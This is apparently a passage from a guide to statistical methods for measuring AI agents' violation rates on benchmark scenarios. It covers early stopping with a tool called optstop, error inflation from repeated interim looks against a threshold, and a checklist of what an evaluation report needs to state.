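The package was tested in nine settings, most of them with 200 items and ten runs per item. In each, all the planned runs went ahead while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping then would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average. For yes-or-no outcomes, it would have avoided 59% to 84% of the runs.

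Stopping early can save much less on a benchmark with 40 scenarios. With Gemini's spread between scenarios, an interval 5 points wide would take more than 1,200 scenarios, even with unlimited runs. The width rule would therefore never apply, and optstop could stop only because further runs no longer narrowed the interval. A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In a simulation of the model for yes-or-no outcomes, intervals with a nominal level of 94% contained the true value only about 80% of the time. None of the nine settings had a rate below 1%, so they did not test the extra caution in step 4, which has a separate test. A violation rate of 2% or 3% would not trigger that caution.

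Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is much safer than stopping when it first excludes a threshold. Suppose an agent's true rate is exactly 25%, and a team adds scenarios in equal batches, calculates a 95% interval after each batch and stops as soon as the whole interval lies above 25%. If the team checks only once, it wrongly reports "above" in 2.5% of studies. With five checks it does so in about 7%, and with ten in nearly 10%. If it kept adding scenarios forever, it would be certain to report "above" eventually. The observed rate at stopping also tends to be too high, because the team stops when chance has pushed it up.

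*Knowing When to Stop* cites a principle that Bayesian conclusions are valid whatever rule ended the data collection. This holds if the model and the prior are right, but it doesn't cap how often a team wrongly concludes that an agent's violation rate is above the limit when it is exactly at the limit. The simplest way for a regulator to control that error rate is to fix the number of looks at the data in advance and divide the permitted error among them. With five looks, using a 99% interval at each one keeps the total chance of this error at 2.5% or less.

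### What a report must state

Readers can check an interval only if the report gives them the data and the choices behind it. The most useful item is a table of the number of violations and valid runs for each scenario and agent. For 40 scenarios and 12 agents, it has 480 cells. Readers can use it to recalculate the rate, the interval and r, to leave out a scenario, or to compare two agents on the same scenarios.

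- **Counts:** violations, valid runs and failed runs for each scenario and agent, with the wording or condition of each run
- **Scenarios:** how the team wrote or selected them, and which share a template or source
- **Claim:** whether it covers these scenarios or new ones, and one scaffold or several
- **Agent:** model version, scaffold, tools and temperature
- **Rate:** the weights, the treatment of failed runs and the severity cutoff
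- **Interval:** the resampling unit, method, confidence level, number of repetitions and random seed
- **Threshold:** the limit, the direction of the test, when the team chose them, and how many other comparisons it made
- **Judge:** who or what labelled the runs, and its error rates against human labels
- **Stopping:** the planned numbers of scenarios and runs, every interim look and the rule for ending the study
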